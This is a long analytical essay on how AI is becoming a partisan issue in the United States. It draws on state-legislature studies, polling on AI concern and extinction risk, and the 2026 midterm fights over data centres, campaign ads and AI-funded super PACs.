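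A party's cues can also push its opponents the other way, as Merkley and Stecula's work on climate scepticism suggested. A president who dismisses a danger may therefore move his supporters towards his view and his opponents away from it, although neither group has learned anything new about the danger.

Issue ownership is the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other on a given issue. The political scientist John Petrocik developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why rival candidates so often talk about different things. Americans have usually trusted Democrats more on health care and schools, and Republicans more on crime and defence. Voters agree that crime is bad, so they judge candidates on who would deal with it better. A Republican candidate therefore gains when the campaign is about crime, even if both candidates promise the same thing.

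A party can gain by claiming an issue that no party owns, and the easiest way to do so is to describe it as part of one of the party's existing issues. A Democrat can present AI as a question of workers' rights and corporate power, while a Republican can present it as a question of national strength. These descriptions lead to different remedies, which may have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

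Party cues divide people over what to do, so they produce a partisan gap in polls on policy. A party can come to own an issue even while both parties state the same goal, such as keeping AI under human control. That ownership shows up only when pollsters ask which party people trust on the issue.

### What set off party conflict in the statehouses

A new issue divides the parties along the usual lines only after someone connects it to an existing dispute. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, Policy & Internet, January 2026) traces how this happened to AI in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. Congress passed little AI legislation in those years, while the states considered more than 150 bills.

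The article names four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set off party conflict or dampen it: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the proposal falls into. Jacobson and colleagues looked for these triggers in a survey of legislators and four case studies of regulation that became law.

A December 2021 email survey of 7,355 state legislators received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. On general questions the parties barely differed. Ninety-six percent of those who answered supported careful management of AI, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. Asked to choose between the view that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and the view that its social and ethical risks were a major concern, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the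 risks.

The parties diverged on questions about the role of government. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats supported formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and 8 percent wanted industry to regulate itself. The gap also depended on how AI was used. Among Democrats, 51 percent thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons the figures were 65 and 29 percent, and for self-driving vehicles they were nearly equal, at 28 and 31 percent.

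The Idaho case shows how redefining a problem can change a vote. Courts there could use software to estimate whether it was safe to release a defendant before trial. Supporters of a 2019 bill to regulate these tools first argued that they could introduce racial bias, and an opponent replied that such bias did not exist. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then shifted the argument to transparency, telling the committee that "we need to see inside the black box". He dropped a requirement that the tools be free of bias and kept one that made their documents public, with no exception for trade secrets. The bill barely got out of committee, but the full Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

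In Illinois, some Republican opposition appeared when the policy tool changed. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify candidates and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. Although it carried no penalties and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", a small group of Republicans voted against it as a burden on small businesses. The amendment also defined the problem as racial bias again, so the case does not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of how the problem was defined.

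Two Colorado bills show that the participants in a debate can affect whether the vote splits by party. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The following year a bill paused the purchase of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. It was much more forceful than the insurance bill, but it won some Republican votes, including from legislators who had fiercely opposed that bill. Six academics supported it, and the association of police chiefs wanted a pause. Only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition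 systems and had little lobbying experience.

The last trigger concerns policy subsystems, the networks of officials, interest groups and experts that deal with a subject such as insurance or policing. Each has its own habits of argument and record of party conflict. AI can fit into many of them, so its regulators can choose the one with the most favourable politics, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Venue shopping, an older idea, means taking a case to a court instead of a legislature, whereas a subsystem shopper may stay in the same legislature and change what the bill seems to be about. The facial recognition bill, for example, covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming a simple argument about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in health benefits, which helped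 legislators see the bill as being about government use of technology instead of criminal justice.

A threatened industry can also lead Republicans to support regulation. The trade association for bail insurance companies played a central part in drafting the Idaho bill, because software that helps courts release more people before trial would reduce its members' business. Established industries usually lobby better than new ones. But Jacobson and colleagues expect such alliances to weaken as threatened industries adapt or disappear and as AI developers learn to lobby in every state. Some of the developers' backers have since begun funding super PACs.

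Agreement on weak rules may also conceal disagreement, which the article calls "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a requirement to notify people about AI use because it implicitly approves that use and heads off stronger rules. Democrats may accept it because nothing else can pass, or as a first step. One Illinois Democrat worried that notification would do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the systems.

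The study has considerable limits. About 2 percent of the legislators answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, and the roughly 43 Democrats are too few for exact comparisons. The case studies include only bills that became law, so they miss any that failed because of party conflict. The two Colorado bills differed in all four triggers, and four cases are too few to show which trigger mattered most. All the evidence dates from before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety".

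None of the bills concerned AI catastrophe, but the triggers suggest where agreement on it would be difficult. It helps that losing control of AI is a new problem without a party history, and that academics, whom legislators of both parties were willing to consult on ethical risks, have been among the most prominent people warning about it. The remedy is harder to agree on, because a binding limit on what companies may train is formal regulation of private business. A forceful measure can still win Republican votes, as the Colorado bill on facial recognition did, but that bill mainly restricted what the government could buy.

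### Do leaders or voters move first?

Even if legislators divide over AI, their voters may not follow. Political scientists have debated for decades whether voters follow party leaders, mostly by studying how the American parties came to divide on race and culture. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that leaders move first. As Saunders summarises them, party leaders took positions on race after 1964 and voters followed. Alan Abramowitz and Saunders argued in 1998 that voters contributed at least as much to the division. As the parties' positions became clearer, people who already had consistently liberal or conservative views could see which party suited them and joined it.

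Both accounts begin with leaders who take clear positions, but they differ over how voters respond. Suppose a Republican machinist is afraid of AI and his party's leaders come out firmly against limiting it. If voters adopt their leaders' views, he will probably come to worry less. If voters choose the party that shares their views, he will stay worried, and if he cares enough he will end up voting Democratic.

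According to Saunders, if Carmines and Stimson are right, party leaders will decide what the AI question becomes. If he and Abramowitz are right, people will divide according to their existing commitments on technology, jobs, regulation and innovation, whoever is running policy. A campaigner who wants to keep AI out of party conflict should concentrate on a few leaders in each party if the first account is right, but winning them over would only delay the division if the second is.

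In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders discusses another explanation, from the economist Arnold Kling, who thinks that most people have a social identity, such as Irish Catholic or Southern white, and that their politics follows from it. Abramowitz and Saunders had compared the two explanations in 2006, using national election surveys from 1952 to 2004, and found that party loyalty tracked ideology more closely than social group membership. In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders is less confident, writing that ideology has itself become a social identity, so it is often impossible to tell which one is guiding a particular voter.

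### General concern about AI

Polls can show how far AI has become identified with a party, but only if questions about different things are kept separate. The longest series measures general concern. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who say they are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party.

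| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | All adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 45 | 37 |
| 2022 | 31 | 45 | 38 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 | 52 |
| 2024 | 46 | 55 | 51 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 | 52 |

The share of all adults concerned about AI was the same in 2023 and 2026, but the parties changed places. In 2023 Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned, and in June 2026 they were 7 points less likely. This 20-point swing only partly resembles capture, because the gap between the parties was about half as large in 2026 as in 2023.

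Most of the movement came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern did not change significantly among moderates in either party or among the small groups of conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans.

This pattern favours the view that people take their positions from party leaders. Conservatives had the same general outlook in 2023, when they were more worried than liberals, so their outlook alone cannot explain why they are now less worried. The people whose views changed most were probably those who follow politics most closely and hear the most cues from leaders. The parties drew level in 2025, in Pew's first survey after Donald Trump returned to the presidency and his administration began to promote rapid AI development.

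A defender of voter sorting could point out that AI changed a great deal after 2023, which may have given a liberal office worker new reasons to worry about it. Pew Research Center also found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share barely moved, from 70 to 68 percent. Each party's membership also changes, and yearly averages cannot show whether a worried Republican stopped worrying or stopped being a Republican. Pollsters would have to follow the same people over several years to find out. But AI would have had to move a great many people from one party to the other to account for the whole swing, and few voters name it among their main reasons for choosing a party.

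### Extinction, regulation and trust

By the autumn of 2026 several pollsters were asking about the danger of AI. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of Americans said there was a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Economist and YouGov asked how serious the risks were in a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the results. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of development from 24 to 28 September, as Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The table shows these answers beside those to Pew's question from June.

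| Answer | Poll, 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 68 | 55 | 13 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 63 | 47 | 16 |
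| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov, September | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 66 | 36 | 30 |

Different pollsters use different wording and samples, so small differences between rows mean little. But three rows come from a single poll that asked people how large each risk was. The gap between the parties was 13 points for losing the ability to make decisions, 30 for economic inequality, and in between for extinction. Inequality was a party issue long before AI, so the result fits the argument of Jacobson and colleagues that AI divides the parties most when someone connects it to an existing party dispute. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and of its eliminating many jobs.

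The party gap over the risk of human extinction from AI is fairly modest, at 16 points. The gap over whether climate change should be a top priority was 57 points in January 2020. About a quarter of Republicans see a high risk that AI will end the human race, although their own president has called warnings about AI a "hoax". There is no comparable series of party figures on extinction since 2023, so it is hard to say whether the gap is growing.

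The parties seem to agree on the goal of control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. The same was true of protecting workers. The question about control mentioned no trade-offs, which made it easy to agree. The parties differed on other aims. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China, and Democrats about limiting environmental harm.

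Support for regulation is broad, but there is less evidence on how it divides by party. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 55 percent thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. Asked which was more important, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The article gives no breakdown by party. The nearest substitute is the AP-NORC question about pace, to which 54 percent of Republicans answered that AI was developing too fast. If Republican leaders oppose a slowdown, many of their voters will be torn between their party and their own views.

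Neither party clearly owns AI as an issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, well within the 2.9-point margin of error. The most common answer, at 39 percent, was that neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Trump's handling of AI had the approval of 31 percent, while 67 percent disapproved.

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September, found instead that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue, and that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. Rasmussen polled voters, while AP-NORC polled all adults, which may account for part of the difference. The 39 percent in the AP-NORC poll might also lean towards one party if pressed. If the Democrats do come to own the issue, it may help them win elections on AI,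 but it would also give Republican leaders less reason to talk about the danger.

### Does ideology or perceived risk count for more?

Outside the United States, left-right ideology has had little effect on how people want to regulate AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

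Each proposal had three features: its purpose (protecting people from harm by AI or promoting innovation), its makers (governments or technology firms) and its scope (national or international). Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant.

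People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. People on the left and right did not differ in the rules they preferred, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that left-wing respondents would be more attached to rules made by governments. Perceived risk also affected whether people thought AI needed regulation, but ideology did not.

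The survey's evidence that fear of AI matters more than politics has several limits. The survey measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. These are economic opinions, and many Americans vote for a party whose economic opinions they do not share. Only about a seventh of the respondents were from the United States, so a division among Americans could disappear in the combined result. None of the proposals named a party, so the experiment measured what people want before they receive a party cue.

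Perceived risk also varies by party in the American polls. If a party's leaders persuade its supporters that AI is not dangerous, those supporters will want less regulation. A statistical model that includes both risk and ideology will show this as an effect of perceived risk, even though the party's leaders changed that perception.

A German study found a larger role for politics. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European rules were adequate and on their political alignment, measured by whether the party they intended to vote for was left, right or other. Voting intention is closer to party identity than answers to a set of economic questions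 are, and the parties also had a specific proposed law to disagree about.

A more direct test would use Cohen's method. Researchers would describe the same bill to limit AI development to three random groups, telling one that Democrats sponsored it, another that Republicans did, and the third nothing about sponsorship. The differences between the groups would show how many cross-pressured people follow their party, the quantity q that decided the hypothetical vote on AI limits. Lundgren and Tallberg's results are a reasonable guide only to how the third group would respond.

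### Divisions inside each party

Party leaders cannot give a clear cue while they disagree among themselves, and in 2026 both parties were divided internally over AI. In May, Saunders mapped the division with two crossing lines, one between Democrats and Republicans and the other between supporters and opponents of AI.

| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Lina Khan, Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, some large trade unions | Reid Hoffman, Ritchie Torres, Gavin Newsom, Alex Bores |
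| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon | JD Vance, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk |

The Democrats against AI have two complaints. Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and Senator Warren object mainly to the market power of technology companies. Senator Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the unions object to machines replacing workers. Saunders thinks the pro-AI Democrats, such as the investor Reid Hoffman, are a minority among their party's policymakers. The pro-AI Republicans have the advantage of holding power. They include the vice-president; Sacks, whom Trump made responsible for AI policy; and several investors who gave heavily to Trump's campaign.

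Opponents of AI in the two parties sound alike and cooperate somewhat on slogans. The Straits Times reported in September that both Sanders and Bannon, a close ally of Trump, were calling for federal action. Saunders notes, however, that the two sides want different things. Khan tried to block mergers, while Senator Hawley wants to ban TikTok and change the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. None of these measures would stop a company from training a dangerous model. A bipartisan alliance against technology companies could therefore achieve its goals without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

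The map also has no place for people who think AI is both very useful and very dangerous, a view held by several laboratory heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest models in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Bores, a New York legislator, appears among the supporters of AI because of his bill to pay people a dividend from it, but he also sponsored his state's law on frontier AI safety. People concerned with catastrophe can learn more from whether a politician would accept a limit on AI than from whether he likes it.

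Saunders sees this quarrel among donors, staff and policy experts as a new division that cuts across the parties. But he expects AI to be absorbed into the existing divisions among ordinary voters, as trade and immigration were, which amounts to capture. Kling objected to the map on the same grounds. He thinks AI matters intensely only to the college-educated core of the Democratic Party, where opposition to it becomes one more left-wing cause. Saunders accepts this for now.

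In the figures Saunders cites from the spring of 2026, about 20 percent of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56 percent unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly at 33 percent each. One explanation is that AI threatens the value of a college degree, and degrees have become central to who is a Democrat. But Saunders acknowledges that older white Democrats account for much of the hostility, and that younger and better-educated Democrats are slightly friendlier to AI. He gives some weight to a simpler explanation, that Democrats dislike a technology whose most visible owners and promoters are Musk, Thiel and Sacks, which would be another case of people taking a cue from the side they oppose. Republican discontent is more often about who pays for data centres and electricity, and he finds no group on the right that has made opposing AI part of its identity.

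Parties can absorb AI more easily because voters give it low priority. Saunders cites Pew polling in which it ranked well below inflation, immigration, health care, abortion and crime. A voter who wants limits on AI but cares more about those issues has little reason to break with their party over AI. Leaders of both parties can therefore settle their position on AI without losing many votes, at least until voters care more about it.

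Saunders thinks two developments might change that. One is a popular backlash, which the political scientist Andy Hall expects if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI. The other is a spread of the local protests against data centres. Saunders says that if either happens and voters still do not divide over AI within an election or two, he will conclude that he mistook a quarrel among donors for a new political division. Kling makes a bolder prediction, that the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks in favour of AI. Both developments Saunders describes would bring voters into the conflict because of their wages or electricity bills, and neither requires them to fear losing control of AI.

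## Jobs, electricity bills and data centres in the 2026 elections

By November 2026, protests against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, had grown from scattered local disputes into a theme of campaign advertising across the country and of ballot measures in ten states. This was one of the two developments that Saunders was watching for. The midterm elections of 3 November were the first large test of what American voters do when AI becomes a political issue, and of which part of it they care about.

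### Why a nearby grievance has the advantage

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can punish their representative for a bad result only if they notice it, connect it with something the government did, and see what the representative contributed.

A data centre passes this test easily. In November 2025 the city commission of Piqua, Ohio, approved a project for Meta, the owner of Facebook. A year later residents banned large data centres by two to one and removed three of the commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Anyone in Piqua could find out where the site was and how each commissioner had voted. Loss of control over advanced AI, by contrast, has not yet harmed anyone in Piqua, the companies that might cause it are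 far away, and no local official has voted for it.

Ohio also had an arena for the fight, because residents of its cities can vote to amend the city charter. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes how Conserve Ohio, a statewide coalition of lawyers and volunteers, helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures. A city controls the use of its own land but not what a company trains on computers elsewhere, so people who feared AI catastrophe still had no such arena.

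A remote danger can still become a ballot issue, as nuclear war did in 1982 through the freeze campaign. Those votes were only advisory, though, whereas most of the Ohio measures had legal force, which gave people a stronger reason to turn out.

### Jobs are a harder grievance to vote on

Losing a job is a deeply personal grievance, and many more Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs than expect it to end the human race. In surveys that Pew published in 2025, 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of AI experts.

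However, people tend to expect AI to affect other workers more than themselves. In a Pew survey published in 2023, 62 percent of Americans thought AI would have a major effect on workers in general over the next twenty years, but only 28 percent thought it would have a major effect on them personally. Democrats are also far more likely than Republicans to expect AI to increase inequality.

Workers also can't easily tell whether they lost their jobs to software. An employer may blame weak sales, interest rates or foreign competition, and the worker has no way to check. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu used a 2016 national election survey to compare Americans whose jobs were at higher and lower risk of automation. Those at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she allowed for the usual explanations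 of such views. She concluded that people tend to blame foreigners for economic losses and overlook machines. If this holds for AI, a wave of lay-offs could intensify existing conflicts over trade and immigration, and would not necessarily produce the backlash against AI that Andy Hall expects. But Wu studied a period when few people were talking about automation, and by 2026 the heads of AI companies were themselves predicting that their products would replace workers.

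Above all, people could not vote on jobs, since no city can stop a bank in another state from replacing its clerks. Electricity bills mattered as much to household budgets, and they were linked to data centres, which a town could refuse.

### What the exit polls asked

The exit polls asked voters how much "AI and data centers" had mattered in their vote for Congress. Twenty-three percent called the subject crucial and 33 percent called it a major factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* quoted the combined 56 percent from NBC, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also put the total at over half.

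CBS interviewed thousands of voters, some at polling places on election day and others in the preceding weeks, since many Americans now vote early or by post. SSRS, the research firm that ran the networks' voter polls in 2025, combined interviews at polling places with mailed invitations, telephone calls, text messages and two online panels, one recruited at random and the other made up of volunteers. A mixture like this reaches people whom a traditional exit poll would miss, but the volunteers may differ from other voters in ways that weighting does not correct.

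In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor were more likely to back the Democratic candidate, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation of technology. CBS found the same among people who opposed a data centre in their own community. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

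Those Republicans are the cross-pressured voters in the earlier calculation, and most of them voted for their party. Where a local measure was on the same ballot, they could vote against the data centre and still vote for the party whose president wanted it built. Californians had done much the same with the nuclear freeze in 1982.

In the question, "AI and data centers" could mean electricity bills, job losses, deepfakes, a noisy cooling plant or human extinction, and a person worried about any one of these would give the same answer. A voter who wanted more data centres could also call the subject crucial. Someone who had decided months earlier to vote against President Trump's party might well say that prices, corruption and data centres were all major factors, even though none of them had changed their vote.

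CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. This is evidence that opinions on AI and data centres are related. It does not show which opinion came first, since someone who has fought a data centre for a year may have come to dislike everything associated with it, including AI.

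AI did very badly in other polls that made people choose between issues. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, less than 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change. Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted that it got 3 percent in NBC's October poll. Even in several NBC exit polls that let voters call more than one issue crucial, AI came last, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption.

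These results are compatible because, as in Zhu's study, respondents had to choose between issues only when asked for the single most important problem. Together they show that most voters cared about the issue but hardly any put it first. In terms of the voting rule, its salience was too low to outweigh party for most of the people it pulled away from their party.

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. Forty-three percent of voters trusted neither, slightly more than the share of all adults who said so to AP-NORC in September. Data centres may be different. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Hart Research, which works mainly for Democrats, conducted the poll, and Climate Power, which campaigns for climate policy, published it, so both had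 an interest in the result. If the advantage is real, voters could come to see data centres as a Democratic issue without seeing AI as one.

### What the advertisements were about

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in Otterbein and Thompson (2026), *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*. This was about 1.5 percent of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact expected advertisers to spend over the whole election cycle. Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents the rest. More than half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans nothing.

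The imbalance was recent. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) analysed AdImpact's data from January to August and found the parties almost level, with over $22 million supporting Republicans and over $21 million supporting Democrats, although more than half of the Republican money had gone to Georgia. These totals depend on which advertisements the analyst includes. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) gave AdImpact's figure in early September as $7.6 million for 15,000 television airings, about a sixth of NPR's total from the same firm's data.

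The two parties mostly said the same thing about data centres. NPR found candidates on both sides complaining about tax breaks and rising electricity bills. One group promised that David Crowley, the Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, would stop data centres from driving up energy bills, and another promised that Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, would protect families from them. When Axios asked AdImpact for a commercial that openly promoted data centres, the firm could not find one.

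Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) has the most careful evidence on ad content. Pew collected 20,751 political ads that mentioned data centres between 1 January and 24 October. It classified them with a language model, after a test on 300 ads in which the model agreed with trained people 95 percent of the time. The share of ads supporting data centres fell from 42 percent in January to 3 percent in October, while the share criticising them rose from 31 percent to 57 percent.

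For the last three months of that period, Pew recorded how often the ads raised certain subjects.

| Subject raised in ads about data centres | Share of ads (%) |
|---|---|
| Large corporations | 30 |
| Energy use | 24 |
| Environment | 17 |
| Water | 15 |

Nearly half of the ads critical of data centres discussed the corporations behind them, such as technology and utility companies. The ads that focused on jobs were those in favour. "Jobs" therefore usually meant the work a new data centre would bring to a town, and voters would have heard little about the risk of losing office jobs to the software running inside it.

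Democratic and Republican candidates were about equally critical when they raised the subject, but Democrats raised it much more often. Of the ads for particular candidates, 72 percent promoted Democrats and 15 percent Republicans. This looks more like the beginning of issue ownership than capture, because the main dissenter was the president, not a whole party. According to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Trump said that communities that rejected data centres would become "backwards and poor", but few Republican candidates wanted to repeat this in an ad.

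Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, makes a larger claim in *The AI Election* (2026). It found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. It counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns that used them. It searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts and the public ad libraries of Meta and Google from 1 July to 30 October, then reviewed the matches by hand. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, such as tax breaks for companies whose owners had given money to Trump.

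The report is openly advocacy. It urges Democrats to press on with what it calls "potentially" a winning message, and it treats a campaign's decision to run an ad as evidence that the ad works. Its search terms were also broad, including "surveillance" and "online safety" along with "data center" and "big tech", so the 136 races include some where the ads were about children's use of social media and had little to do with AI.

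But the search terms did not cover AI catastrophe, the subject that began the public debate in 2023. Tech Oversight did not search for "extinction", "superintelligence" or "loss of control", so it would have missed an ad that warned of them without also mentioning a data centre or big technology companies. Pew had no category for them either, and AdImpact's totals cover data centres. It is therefore unknown how often candidates mentioned catastrophe. Tech Oversight noted some candidates "warning of AI's dangers", but that phrase does not specify which dangers. Given the themes that dominated, catastrophe was probably not a common one, and campaigns had little reason to choose it over electricity bills for a thirty-second ad. Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026) describes a commercial that invited people to "save humanity" by sending their urine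 to AI data centres, but it was an ad for the drinks brands Liquid Death and Garage Beer.

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, was the clearest exception among prominent candidates. He called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and he said AI was the most important issue of the election. But he explicitly tied it to jobs and affordability (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). He won, which suggests that a candidate can link demands about catastrophic AI risk to voters' more immediate concerns without losing, although it doesn't show how many of his voters knew about the proposed ban.

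### Forty out of forty-one

The most quoted result of the night was the success of local measures against data centres. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 contests, and voters favoured limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

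Other counts differ, with Engadget giving 45 measures and the Ohio Capital Journal 47, as WOWO reported. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker behind some of these figures, includes bans, zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions. The total depends on which kinds of measure are counted, but the trend is in the same direction whichever definition is used.

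The Cato Institute warned against reading too much into the tally, because about half of the measures were in Ohio and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. WVXU lists all 21 Ohio measures, so they can be sorted by type.

| Type of measure in Ohio | Number | Vote for the restrictive side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 3 | 76–82 |
| Ban above a set level of power use | 8 | 61–80 |
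| Public vote or zoning review for large developments | 3 | 53–60 |
| Conditions on tax breaks, and noise limits | 1 | 87 |
| Referendum on a zoning change or agreement | 5 | 79 or more |
| Advisory question | 1 | 87 |

Four of the five referendums were in Wilmington, where voters reversed the rezoning of four neighbouring pieces of land for what was essentially one project. Counted by measure, these are four victories. The total of 21 also excludes that night's votes on individual officials, which recalled the three commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana.

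The three Ohio measures that received 60 percent or less did not single out data centres, at least as WVXU described them. Two townships voted on a review process for "higher-impact development", and Grove City voted on whether any project above a certain size should need a citywide vote. Harwood's defeated measure was broadly similar. Voters were much keener to stop data centres than to control large building projects in general, but four measures in four different places are thin evidence, and towns that chose milder measures may have been less aggrieved to begin with.

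Measures also reach the ballot mostly where people have already organised against a project, so 40 out of 41 does not mean that 98 percent of American towns would vote the same way, though polls suggest that most would. About 70 percent of Americans told Gallup in the spring that they opposed a data centre in their area, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. A poll of 1,650 Ohio adults for Ohio Northern University put opposition at 55 percent. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell (2026) cites in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 71 percent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new construction. The difference between the two Ohio results probably reflects the wording, since supporting a pause is a smaller commitment than opposing a data centre.

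Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. In a Wisconsin poll cited in MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, 77 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits. The 15-point gap is about the same as the gap between the parties over the risk of extinction, but on data centres majorities of both parties were on the same side.

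### The super PACs that avoided AI

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, entered the campaign because of AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, to keep its position from becoming tied to a single party.

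Public First and Leading the Future spent most heavily in the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to put their primary spending at $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law on frontier AI safety, who was seeking a Democratic nomination for the House. By Stan's slightly higher figures, Public First spent roughly $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

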